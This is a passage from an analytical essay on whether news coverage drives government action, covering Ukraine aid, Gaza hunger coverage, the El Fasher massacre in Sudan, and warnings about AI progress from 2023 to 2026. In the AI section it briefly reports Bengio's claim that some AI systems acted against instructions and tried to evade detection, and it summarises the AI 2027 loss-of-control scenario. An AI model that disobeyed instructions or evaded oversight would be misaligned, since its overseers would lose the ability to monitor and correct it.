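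Private donors behaved differently from governments. *Charitable Giving in Wartime* (Klymak, Kosenko and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost 2.9 million donations to Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity that buys equipment for the army. It compares each day's donations with the number of civilians killed and of media reports. A 1 per cent rise in media mentions of military activity increased that day's donations by about $2,600, and further donations over the following days brought the total increase to about $8,100. The response peaked the day after an event and then faded. The estimate reasonably assumes that casualties can affect coverage on the same day but coverage cannot affect casualties. It is less certain that donors were reacting to the reports, since many of them presumably lived under the same missile attacks.

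Coverage may still have made it easier for governments to keep giving aid. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* describes experiments in which Americans who read about civilian casualties felt more empathy for the victims and became more willing to support American involvement. Governments also asked little of their voters. The aid put no allied soldiers in combat, and although it had reached €267 billion by the end of 2024, the Kiel Institute calculates that Germany, Britain and the United States had each spent less than 0.2 per cent of national output a year on it, comparable to minor domestic subsidies for diesel fuel or company cars.

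*The Russia-Ukraine War Reveals the Limits of “CNN Effect”*, a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, concludes that coverage reinforced what allied governments already wanted to do. The evidence on aid supports this. The commentary also treats the continuing war as proof that visibility no longer restrains violence. That argument is weaker because nobody expected Western news coverage to stop the Russian army.

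### Has the effect weakened since the 1990s?

In 2013, as Obama was deciding what to do about Ghouta, Robinson argued that coverage was much less likely to drive major foreign-policy decisions than in the 1990s. He gave three reasons. First, the "war on terror" after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had again given officials and journalists a shared view of the world, as anti-communism once had. Second, governments had become better at persuasion. Before invading Iraq in 2003, for example, the White House set up a group to run a media campaign about Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons, and a British government dossier led to the headline "Brits 45 minutes from doom". Third, audiences had scattered across so many channels and websites that they were harder to mobilise, and people who disliked hard news could avoid it.

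Bahador had disputed the idea of a decline two years earlier, in the journal *Media, War & Conflict*. He reasoned that if journalists had returned to following the government's agenda, coverage should have shifted towards conflicts in the war on terror and away from others. He counted stories about eight conflicts in six American, British and Japanese news outlets, for the seven years up to 2001 and the seven years after. He then compared the counts with the recorded deaths. The table shows five of the eight conflicts.

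| Conflict | Deaths, 1995–2001 | Deaths, 2002–2008 | Share of stories, 1995–2001 | Share of stories, 2002–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 242 | 26,545 | 15.0% | 54.7% |
| Afghanistan | 22,713 | 16,421 | 12.6% | 17.7% |
| Somalia | 1,012 | 6,266 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Sudan | 14,656 | 20,413 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| DR Congo | 24,263 | 9,489 | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Somalia is Bahador's best evidence. It became a front in the war on terror and its conflict grew much deadlier, but its share of the coverage fell. He concludes that reporters followed Western soldiers both before and after 2001, and that the war on terror made little difference to coverage where no Western troops were fighting.

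He also points out that stories about Sudan and Congo, which had little to do with terrorism, rose by 35 per cent. But the total number of stories nearly doubled, mostly because of Iraq, so the two countries' combined share fell from 5.4 to 3.8 per cent. That fall is at least compatible with the decline he disputes. And if reporters go where Western governments send troops, governments were setting much of the news agenda in both periods, which counts against the CNN effect.

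Bahador's story counts cannot settle the disagreement, because Robinson was writing about decisions. Robinson's view that coverage works through disputes among officials is more relevant, because such disputes did not end in 2001. They were muted before the Iraq war, when few people in power would openly question the claims about weapons, and sceptical coverage was scarce. Bahador suspects that this had more to do with President George W. Bush's preference for loyal advisers than with the war on terror. If he is right, the influence of coverage depends more on the president than on the decade. The contrast between Obama and Trump fits this explanation better than it fits a steady decline.

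Robinson's point about scattered audiences may matter less than it seems to. Even in the 1990s, television put pressure on leaders mostly indirectly, through legislators, columnists and colleagues. Patterson described much the same routine under Obama, when officials read the mainstream press at five in the morning "because that's really what matters in Washington", and by the time they reached work they had to react to it. Large audiences also remained. In 2022 some 20 million Americans watched the evening news on the three old networks on an average weekday, about four times as many as watched the main cable news channels in prime time.

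News organisations also still tend to cover the same events. *Alignment, Fractures, and Alternating Leadership in the Global Media Coverage* (2025) examined 190,864 Facebook posts about Ukraine by 112 news outlets on five continents. The outlets covered major developments, such as weapons deliveries and nuclear threats, at the same time but framed them differently. Such differences in framing would leave the agenda-setting effect largely intact but make it harder for coverage to build agreement on what a government should do.

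Gilboa and his co-authors want researchers to stop treating "the media" as a single national force. They propose studying six levels together (local, national, regional, international, global and social media) and tracing how a story changes as it passes between them. Syria shows why this could be useful. The film from Ghouta began with local activists, spread on social media, reached American television and ended up in a presidential speech. But Western governments were also paying for some of the opposition's media work. Doucet cites a *Guardian* report that British contractors "effectively run a press office" for rebel fighters, and she often got calls from a British aide when she reported on them. Footage that seems to come from independent local activists may therefore be partly shaped by the governments it is supposed to put pressure on. Tracing a video back to its source would reveal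 this, but finding out whether it changed a decision would still require, as in Somalia, a dated record of what officials had decided before they saw it.

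## Sudan and Gaza since 2023: which crises get covered, and when

In Livingston's count of the thirteen worst emergencies of 1995 and early 1996, Bosnia had 13 per cent of the people at risk. It got 44 per cent of the mentions in the *Washington Post*, 46 per cent in the *New York Times*, 61 per cent on National Public Radio and about two-thirds on ABC and CNN. Sudan had 14 per cent of the people at risk and between 0.6 and 3.5 per cent of the mentions. Many of the Bosnia stories must have been about diplomacy and American troops, so not all of them show attention to suffering.

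The imbalance was at least as large thirty years later. Dragomir and Marks (2025), in *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report*, collected 78,667 articles on ten crises from English-language news organisations, most of them Western. Gaza, where 3.3 million people needed aid, averaged 58.5 articles a day after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The Democratic Republic of Congo, where 21.2 million people needed aid, averaged 1.5. Gaza had about 250 times as many articles per person in need as Congo. Ukraine averaged 19.4 articles a day, and Chad averaged about one every 17 days.

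The number of people in need is a crude measure. Almost everyone in Gaza needed aid, compared with roughly a fifth of Congo's population, and Americans had reason to follow a war that Israel fought partly with American weapons. These reasons explain the gap between coverage and need but do not narrow it. Dragomir and Marks also write that neglected crises lose money and political attention, but their data cannot show this because they counted articles, not government decisions.

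Natural disasters are a fairer comparison, because fewer of them involve the reporting country's foreign policy. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined how 466 news sources in 123 countries responded to 3,769 disasters abroad. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign coverage of the affected country rose by an average of 7.4 per cent. It rose by 2.1 per cent after a wildfire and 1.3 per cent after a storm, but did not reliably rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

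Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people, but journalists gave more weight to deaths in countries with close social ties to their own. By the study's estimates, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would increase German coverage by about the same percentage as one that killed 43 in Italy. In the Indian press, 45 deaths in Bangladesh would have the same effect as 100 in Italy, so neglect of distant victims is not limited to Western media. The estimates probably understate the gap in Germany, because German newspapers presumably already write more about Italy, so the same percentage increase means more articles.

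Even so, the type of disaster, its length, its death toll and the ties between countries together explained only 19 per cent of the variation in coverage. Much of the rest may depend on what else was in the news that week. Eisensee and Strömberg used this chance variation in their study of disaster relief.

### Hunger in Gaza

Gaza was the most heavily covered of the ten crises, but journalists covered hunger there only intermittently. Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *A Continuing Crisis, an Intermittent Story* (2026) counted articles on the subject in the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and CNN. The events in the table include findings of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international system for rating hunger.

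| Month | Articles | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 81 | The United States starts dropping food from the air and announces a floating pier |
| April 2024 | 34 | Israeli strikes kill seven foreign and local aid workers |
| June 2024 | 15 | The IPC finds 95 per cent of people at crisis level or worse |
| July 2024 | 2 | Severe hunger continues |
| August and September 2024 | 1 each | Severe hunger continues |
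| May 2025 | 50 | Israel lets in some aid after an eleven-week blockade; a new distribution system opens |
| June 2025 | 21 | The new system continues |
| July 2025 | 68 | Hunger worsens |
| August 2025 | 30 | The IPC classifies famine in Gaza Governorate, which Israel disputes |

Hunger was about as widespread when the coverage collapsed as when it returned. The IPC put 95 per cent of the population at crisis level or worse in June 2024 and 93 per cent in May 2025. These percentages don't show that hunger became more severe in the summer of 2025, when more than half a million people were in the worst category. That can explain part of the second peak, but the IPC's figures don't explain why the number of articles fell from 81 to two in four months. Journalists returned to the subject when they had something new to report, such as the blockade or the distribution system. The famine classification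 did not start the 2025 wave of coverage, because most of the articles came before it.

In a closer reading of 180 of the articles, from December 2023 to May 2024, 86 per cent identified Israel as responsible for the conditions causing hunger, although more than half of those used no legal or criminal language. The government of Qatar owns Al Jazeera and has its own interests in the conflict, but the counts are simple enough for others to repeat. The study did not count how often journalists also criticised the British or US government, which is the criticism that matters in Robinson's model.

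In late July 2025, newspapers across Europe and North America ran front-page photographs of emaciated children. Governments then took several steps, which the table below ranks on Gowing's scale.

| Date in 2025 | Measure | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 July | France says it will recognise a Palestinian state | Strategic, but only in diplomacy |
| Late July | Britain promises to speed up the evacuation of sick children | Cosmetic |
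| 27 July | Israel starts daily pauses in the fighting in parts of Gaza | Tactical |
| 27 July | Jordan and the United Arab Emirates resume airdrops | Cosmetic |
| 29 July | Britain says it will recognise a Palestinian state unless Israel meets certain conditions | Strategic, but only in diplomacy |
| 8 August | Germany stops approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza | Tactical |
| 21 to 22 September | Britain, Canada, Australia, France and others recognise a Palestinian state | Strategic, but only in diplomacy |

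Recognition of a Palestinian state is the hardest to rank. It ended the decades-old British and French position that recognition should wait for a peace process, but it brought no food into Gaza. Both governments had also been moving towards it. President Macron had said in April that France might recognise a Palestinian state within months, and the Labour Party had promised recognition in its 2024 manifesto. The coverage may have determined which week the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, made his announcement, but he was also responding to France's decision and to a letter from more than 200 members of Parliament.

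Germany imposed its restriction on the day Israel's security cabinet approved a plan to take Gaza City, and lifted it in November, after a ceasefire. The Israeli plan explains the restriction better than the reports of hunger do. The Israeli pauses fit the timing of the coverage more closely. They followed days of foreign criticism, and Israel's government had until then denied there was starvation.

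President Trump's response is a good test because he said that television had affected him. When a reporter asked on 28 July whether he agreed with the Israeli prime minister that nobody was starving, he said that on television "those children look very hungry". He promised American food centres but went on supporting Israel's campaign. The ceasefire of 10 October was a larger change, and it came after Israel had bombed Hamas negotiators in Qatar, an American ally, and Trump had put forward his own peace plan. By then the number of articles on hunger had been falling for two months.

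The first peak had produced similar responses. In March 2024 the United States dropped food by parachute and announced the pier, which worked for only about 20 days before the military removed it that July. Britain took a firmer step in September 2024, when it suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel. The four news organisations ran only one article on hunger between them that month, so hunger coverage clearly did not prompt the decision, though their continuing coverage of the war in general may have contributed.

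Al Jazeera Journalism Review followed the same four outlets until early August 2026 and found that coverage after the ceasefire still came in bursts, with long quiet periods between them. Severe food shortages and restrictions on aid persisted that summer.

### The warnings about El Fasher

Sudan got far less coverage than Gaza, but outsiders did warn about the danger to its people. War broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias accused of genocide in Darfur, in western Sudan, twenty years earlier. In the spring of 2024 the RSF laid siege to El Fasher, the army's last big city in Darfur.

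Officials and researchers publicly predicted what would happen if El Fasher fell. In April 2024 the American ambassador to the UN said that the city was on the edge of a large-scale massacre. In June the Security Council passed a British resolution demanding that the RSF end the siege. The RSF ignored it, and in April 2025 overran Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people just outside the city. In August the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University published satellite images of earth walls that the RSF was building around El Fasher, which would make it hard to escape. On 2 October the UN's human rights chief called for urgent action to prevent ethnic killings in the city, which fell on 26 October.

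The lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, had also been warning the British government privately. He testified to members of Parliament that before Zamzam fell, he had told the foreign secretary's senior staff that the threat was imminent (International Development Committee, *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026). David Lammy, then foreign secretary, hosted a conference on Sudan in London that April but, by Raymond's account, made no public statement about the danger to the camp. *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan’* (Sheera, 2026) reports that Raymond's warnings went back more than two years and that more than 60,000 people were killed in El Fasher.

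Dragomir and Marks, whose study came out two months before El Fasher fell, list Sudan among the crises that journalists neglected relative to their severity. Few foreign reporters could reach the city, and the siege had cut most communications. When the city fell, RSF fighters filmed themselves shooting captives and posted the videos, the Yale lab found what looked like bodies and bloodstained ground in satellite images, and the massacre became a leading international story for a while. As in Rwanda, the most striking pictures came once the killing was under way.

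Foreign governments then responded with statements, sanctions and relief. Britain called a Security Council session for 30 October. The European Union imposed sanctions on the RSF's deputy leader in November, and Britain did the same to him and three other commanders in December. ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026), published by the watchdog for British aid, gives the government's own account of what followed:

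- In November 2025 it released £7.5 million for Tawila, the town to which many survivors had fled.
- In February 2026 it launched a coalition of countries to prevent atrocities in Sudan, which had grown to seven members by July.
- In April it co-hosted a conference in Berlin where donors pledged more than £1 billion, and paid for three airlifts of relief supplies.

In Gowing's terms, most of these responses were tactical or cosmetic. Britain pledged £146 million at Berlin, the same amount it had budgeted for Sudan the year before. The government did favour Sudan by keeping that sum intact while cutting the rest of the aid budget, but Starmer had promised in early 2025, before the massacre, to protect aid to Sudan. The government had also brought forward £10 million in early October, when conditions in the region were deteriorating but El Fasher was not yet a leading story. The November grant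 is the payment most likely to have been influenced by the coverage, though officials would have known about the survivors in Tawila without it.

Raymond told the committee that the RSF's drones, artillery and mercenaries came from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that Britain should have confronted the UAE government directly. The UAE denies arming the RSF. Asked whether the Foreign Office had put its relationship with the UAE ahead of speaking out about the atrocities, he answered "100%". He is a committed witness and could not see every discussion among ministers, but what happened after the massacre partly supports him. In July 2026 the RSF attacked again, and Novara Media's *UK Fails to Sanction UAE Despite Fears of Imminent Mass Slaughter* found no sign that Britain had taken meaningful action against the UAE. The left-wing outlet was campaigning for sanctions, but the government's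 own list of achievements includes no such action either, only requests to the UAE and other states to help cut off arms. Weeks of heavy coverage had evidently not persuaded ministers to risk the relationship with the UAE.

Sanctions on an ally endanger no soldiers, but they can strain diplomatic relations. Governments also neglect measures that demand even less of them. Matthew Smith, who runs the human rights organisation Fortify Rights, told the same committee that 43 countries had jointly referred Ukraine to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court within days of Russia's invasion. No country has referred the whole situation in Myanmar, although Smith said this would take little more than a letter. Ukraine received more coverage and was also strategically more important to those countries, so the comparison cannot show which of the two made them act.

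In November 2025, three weeks after El Fasher fell, Trump said he would start working to end the war in Sudan because the Saudi crown prince had asked him to.

### Does coverage draw money away from prevention?

Earlier in the war, British officials had drawn up four options for protecting civilians in Sudan, according to an official report seen by the *Guardian* and cited in Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025). One option included an international mechanism to prevent crimes against humanity and sexual violence. The government chose the least ambitious option because it was cutting the aid budget.

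Jakobsen (2000), in *Focus on the CNN Effect Misses the Point*, thought that news coverage did most harm through choices about which crises to cover and when. He argued that journalists ignore most conflicts, and hardly report the others before the violence starts or after it ends. Because attention and money follow coverage, he wrote, donors in the 1990s shifted resources to emergency relief from preventing wars and rebuilding countries, which are more cost-effective. In his view, this indirect influence was far greater than any influence on decisions to intervene or withdraw. A study that looks for officials changing their minds after a broadcast would miss it, because the harm comes from projects going unfunded.

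Jakobsen's first claim, about what journalists cover, has good support. Livingston cites Burundi, where political violence killed some 50,000 people in 1993 and the American networks ignored it. In April 1994 the region's leaders met in Tanzania to discuss peace, and CNN was the only American television channel to mention the meeting. Livingston thinks that Hutu extremists in neighbouring Rwanda began the genocide partly because they feared such talks would succeed, so viewers who had heard nothing about the talks had little chance of understanding the genocide.

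*Worse, Not Better?* (Brante, De Franco and colleagues, 2011) explains why reporters seldom get to a crisis early. A warning concerns something that may never happen, and it takes a lot of background to explain. One article is rarely enough to make readers notice a country, but keeping a correspondent there for weeks costs money and leaves other stories uncovered. The legal scholar Rebecca Hamilton adds that news organisations have closed foreign bureaus and that young freelancers now do some of the work of experienced correspondents.

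Aid and human rights groups might fill the gap, but Fröhlich and Jungblut (2016) found in *Effective and Coherent Media-related Communication During War and Armed Conflicts* that international media paid more attention to groups that spoke up only when something very serious had happened than to groups that issued statements constantly. Citing evidence also helped, but 47 per cent of the groups' texts gave no source for their claims. Well-documented reports of atrocities are therefore more likely to get coverage than warnings meant to prevent them, which have to come earlier, with weaker evidence, and may lead journalists to stop paying attention before the danger arrives.

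Newspapers contain more advance information than Jakobsen's argument implies. Mueller and Rauh (2016) used a computer to sort large quantities of newspaper text into topics, and found that changes in the mix of topics helped predict when a country would fall into conflict, one or two years ahead. The reporters did not necessarily see the wars coming. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, distinguish signs of danger from warnings, and a shift in topics that only a computer can detect is a sign. No minister will act on it until somebody turns it into a statement about what is likely to happen and where.

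Jakobsen's second claim, that coverage takes money from prevention, is much less certain. Aid officials in Scott and colleagues' study denied that coverage influenced their annual budgets, and some donors reserve funds for neglected crises. Donors may also have spent more on relief in the 1990s because more people needed it. Brante and colleagues agree that governments neglect prevention, but they blame overloaded officials, slow decisions at the top and institutions designed to manage crises rather than prevent them, problems that would exist even without television coverage.

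The British decision on Sudan resembles Jakobsen's pattern, since the government rejected the more ambitious plans for prevention and later protected its relief budget. But Sudan had little coverage when officials rejected those plans, and they cited a shortage of money. Coverage of other wars could still have contributed by drawing funds to Ukraine and Gaza. Testing this would require comparing prevention budgets across many years and donors to see whether they fell more after heavily covered emergencies than after equally costly ones with little coverage.

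### When officials listen to warnings

Early reporting matters only if officials pay attention to it. In his study for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Gowing complained that journalists and policymakers tended to assume coverage helped prevent conflicts, although nobody had worked out how. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, led a project that tried to find out. *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), a chapter of the resulting book, describes how the researchers analysed newspaper coverage of eight crises in four Western countries, surveyed analysts, and interviewed correspondents, editors and officials.

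The project also found that decision-makers were as likely to respond to a reporter or aid group they trusted as to their own intelligence services, according to Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011), a blog post by the political scientist Ben O'Loughlin. A few articles by someone they trust may therefore matter more than a large volume of coverage. This fits the experience of the Czech ambassador who learned about Rwanda from one opinion piece. Brante and colleagues add that critical coverage can at least force officials to explain why they are not acting.

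But the project also found that there were fewer real warnings than people remember. Meyer was puzzled by how often people said after a disaster that governments had ignored excellent warnings (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) concludes that earlier researchers had counted too many documents as warnings. Most of the reports that officials received were not plainly presented as warnings, or buried the danger under qualifications and routine news. Whether a warning persuaded anyone also depended on how hard the case was to diagnose, how much the government had at stake in the country, how credible the warners were, what else was on the agenda and what policy officials already favoured.

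The project's claim about Rwanda is too strong. O'Loughlin reports its finding that valid warnings emerged only once the conflict was escalating, and that nobody could have prevented the genocide. But Dallaire, a credible official, sent UN headquarters a specific warning three months before the killing began, though one can argue that his informant was hard to check or that tension was already rising.

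At a discussion of the findings, Piers Robinson objected that journalists could not be relied on to warn of future wars, because reporting from places at risk is dangerous, insurance is expensive, and current events always displace possible ones in the news. He also thought the project overlooked how closely journalists follow politicians. In his view, a newspaper is unlikely to press a warning until someone powerful has taken it up, and by then officials have already heard it.

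Better warnings would probably not have been enough in El Fasher. Raymond's warnings were explicit, named the city, relied on satellite images and listed actions to take. He reached the foreign secretary's staff directly, and told the committee that some members of the Foreign Office's atrocity prevention team had done all they could within the political limits. Meyer and his colleagues can explain the failure, because they count a government's existing policy as a factor, and Britain's included its relationship with the UAE. But their advice to make warnings clearer and more credible would not have removed that obstacle.

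## Warnings of fast AI progress, 2023 to 2026: coverage and government decisions in order

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have often spoken to presidents and prime ministers in person, partly because some of them run AI companies, whereas Nathaniel Raymond had to send his warnings about El Fasher through a minister's staff. Since 2023 they have said that AI systems may become too capable for people to control, and that progress is moving faster than safety research and the law. Governments have responded with orders, summits, state laws and voluntary agreements. Putting the warnings, coverage and decisions in chronological order, as researchers did for Somalia, rules out some claims about what caused what.

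### What the news about AI contains

Coverage of AI surged before the best-known warnings appeared. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a massive increase in AI news afterwards, including in outlets that had paid the subject little attention. A larger share of AI mentions also came in sentences that quoted or commented on someone. Experts who gave warnings in the spring of 2023 therefore found reporters already looking for people to quote. The study compares coverage before and after the release, so it cannot show how much any single warning added.

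Little of this news concerned the danger described in the most alarming warnings. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts coverage from six regions by the kind of risk it mentions. In North America, 50.9 per cent of coverage mentioned societal risks and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal risks or threats to people's rights, but only 6.7 per cent mentioned existential risks. The highest share for existential risks was 9 per cent, in Europe and the Middle East. A politician who felt pressure from the news to act on AI could have addressed privacy or faked images without addressing the speed of progress.

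Politicians may also have had less control over this debate than indexing would predict. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read opinion articles on AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary finding is that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate. But professors write many opinion articles on any technical subject, and ministers have other ways to make policy, so the articles don't show whom the government listened to.

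None of these studies tests whether coverage changed a government's decision. Testing that would require something like Eisensee and Strömberg's use of competing news in studying disasters. A study could, for example, compare warnings that led the news with similar warnings that a bigger story pushed out. National governments have made too few decisions about frontier models (the most capable AI systems) for such a comparison, but American state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year and might provide enough cases.

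### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signers asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

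On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| 2023 | Warnings | Official acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | | An American standards agency publishes guidance on managing AI risks |
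| 22 March | The letter asking for a pause | |
| 29 March | | Britain publishes an AI policy that involves no new law |
| April | Ian Hogarth, an investor, calls in the *Financial Times* for the race to slow down | Britain sets up a £100 million taskforce on advanced models |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, explains why he has left Google | |
| 4 May | | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
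| 24 May | | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, meets the heads of three laboratories |
| 30 May | The statement on extinction | |
| 7 June | | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1 and 2 November | | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England |

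No government imposed the moratorium that the March letter asked for, and the laboratories kept training larger models. When a reporter raised the danger of human extinction at a White House briefing on 30 March, the press secretary replied that the government already had a process for dealing with AI risks.

Biden's order in October did much less than the signers had asked for. It required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests, and it gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. On Gowing's scale this was a tactical response, because it added oversight but still let companies build what they liked.

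Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen faked images of himself and his dog and had heard a computer imitate a human voice. At Camp David, he had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. Reed did not say that either letter had influenced the president.

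The film cannot have started the policy, because it opened in cinemas on 12 July and the White House said on 21 July that it was already developing an executive order. The demonstrations are a more plausible influence, although Reed was talking to reporters as the White House launched the order and had good reason to make the president sound engaged. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, remembered Biden telling his staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace". Public alarm may have added to this haste, which would be an accelerant effect, but Biden gave the speed of the technology as the reason.

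The British summit is a better candidate for agenda-setting. After the statement on extinction, Sunak told reporters that people would "be concerned by the reports" of existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them. A week later he announced the summit. Leaders seldom admit so openly to responding to news reports. But Sunak had met the heads of the laboratories six days before the statement appeared, when the taskforce was already about a month old. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new field. Drafts from his office would show whether officials had proposed a summit before 30 May.

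Hogarth's essay may have mattered more than its readership would suggest. The government made him chairman of the taskforce in June, two months after the essay appeared. But he was already well known as a technology investor, so ministers could have chosen him without reading it.

Neither government had a settled policy on frontier models at the start of 2023, the condition under which Robinson expects coverage to have influence. Both moved in the direction of the warnings, but only with measures that required little of them. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

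### What became of the 2023 measures

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required no action, so by itself it was cosmetic. But Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent institute that tests models, now called the AI Security Institute, and the governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio. Both were tactical responses, and both have lasted.

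President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted less than fifteen months. The change of president is enough to explain the revocation, without news coverage as a cause.

The summits continued but soon turned to other subjects. France hosted one in Paris in February 2025. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that speakers celebrated investment and the organisers relegated discussion of the first full International AI Safety Report to a back room. The opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Companies and researchers had to present their safety work in hotels around the city.

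The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that Britain also refused to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain might have refused because it wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley. That reading is generous, because Britain also had good reason not to antagonize the new American administration.

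### Warnings about speed, and the laws in three states

By 2025 many warnings were about how soon the danger might arrive. RUSI quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could exist as early as 2026 and "almost certainly" would by 2030. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up progress until people lose control of it. That autumn, experts called for an international agreement on *red lines* for AI by the end of 2026, writing that governments had to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

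At least one of these warnings reached the top of the American government. Vice President JD Vance told a *New York Times* columnist in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. But the administration had already made up its mind. At the Paris summit Vance had said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published a plan to speed up AI development, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that got in the way. Vance's interest in the warning had no visible effect on policy, as Robinson's model predicts for a government that is certain of its course.

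State legislators did act, but most of their work began before the forecasts of 2025. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who represented San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, announced in September 2023 that he would write a law on frontier models. The resulting bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their largest models for the ability to cause mass casualties and to build in a way to shut them down. Its official sponsors, who in California often help write the bill, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction.

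The 2023 coverage came before California's bill, but that order is only weak evidence that the coverage influenced the bill. The people who had issued the warning could take their proposals straight to a legislator. The coverage may have made Wiener's colleagues more willing to listen, but the bill did not depend on their learning about the danger from the news.

National news organisations paid most attention to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The coverage followed a political fight, as indexing would predict. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more openness from developers. Wiener put much of this into a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers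 to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

SB 1047 failed, but its less well-known successor passed. The successor requires companies to publish a safety plan, which costs them little, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits if they neglected safety and their models did serious damage. As with foreign disasters, the burden a measure imposed seems to have mattered more than the attention it received.

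Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked as a computer scientist, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025. *AI 2027* appeared a month later, so it cannot have prompted the bill. The legislature passed the bill in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The forecasts could have influenced the votes or her signature, but she also had California's law as a model, and some companies had already accepted it.

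Illinois is the only one of the three states where a law on frontier models clearly came after the warnings of 2025. Its governor signed the bill in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Illinois legislators already had the California and New York laws to build on, so the order of events alone does not show that the warnings mattered.

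All three laws are tactical responses. They require companies to disclose what they are doing about the risks, which is more than any voluntary agreement does, but they don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

### The Trump administration changes course

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, presented this as a major change, which it was compared with the previous year. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the government cannot block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order offers national-security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking, which suggests officials were responding more to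 an ability the models already had than to forecasts of future progress.

The warnings became more public in September. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote online that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Bengio, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio told the Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Amodei warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond their developers' control.

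France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister said that capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology policy director, replied that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report. Russia's representative wanted each country to set its own controls. Hearing the warnings directly from the people who build the systems did not bring these governments closer to agreement.

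Six days later Trump met more than a dozen technology executives at the White House and took two steps. One was an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's explanation that he was trying to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If so, he was responding to the pressure, but only cosmetically, since the order did not change the technology itself.

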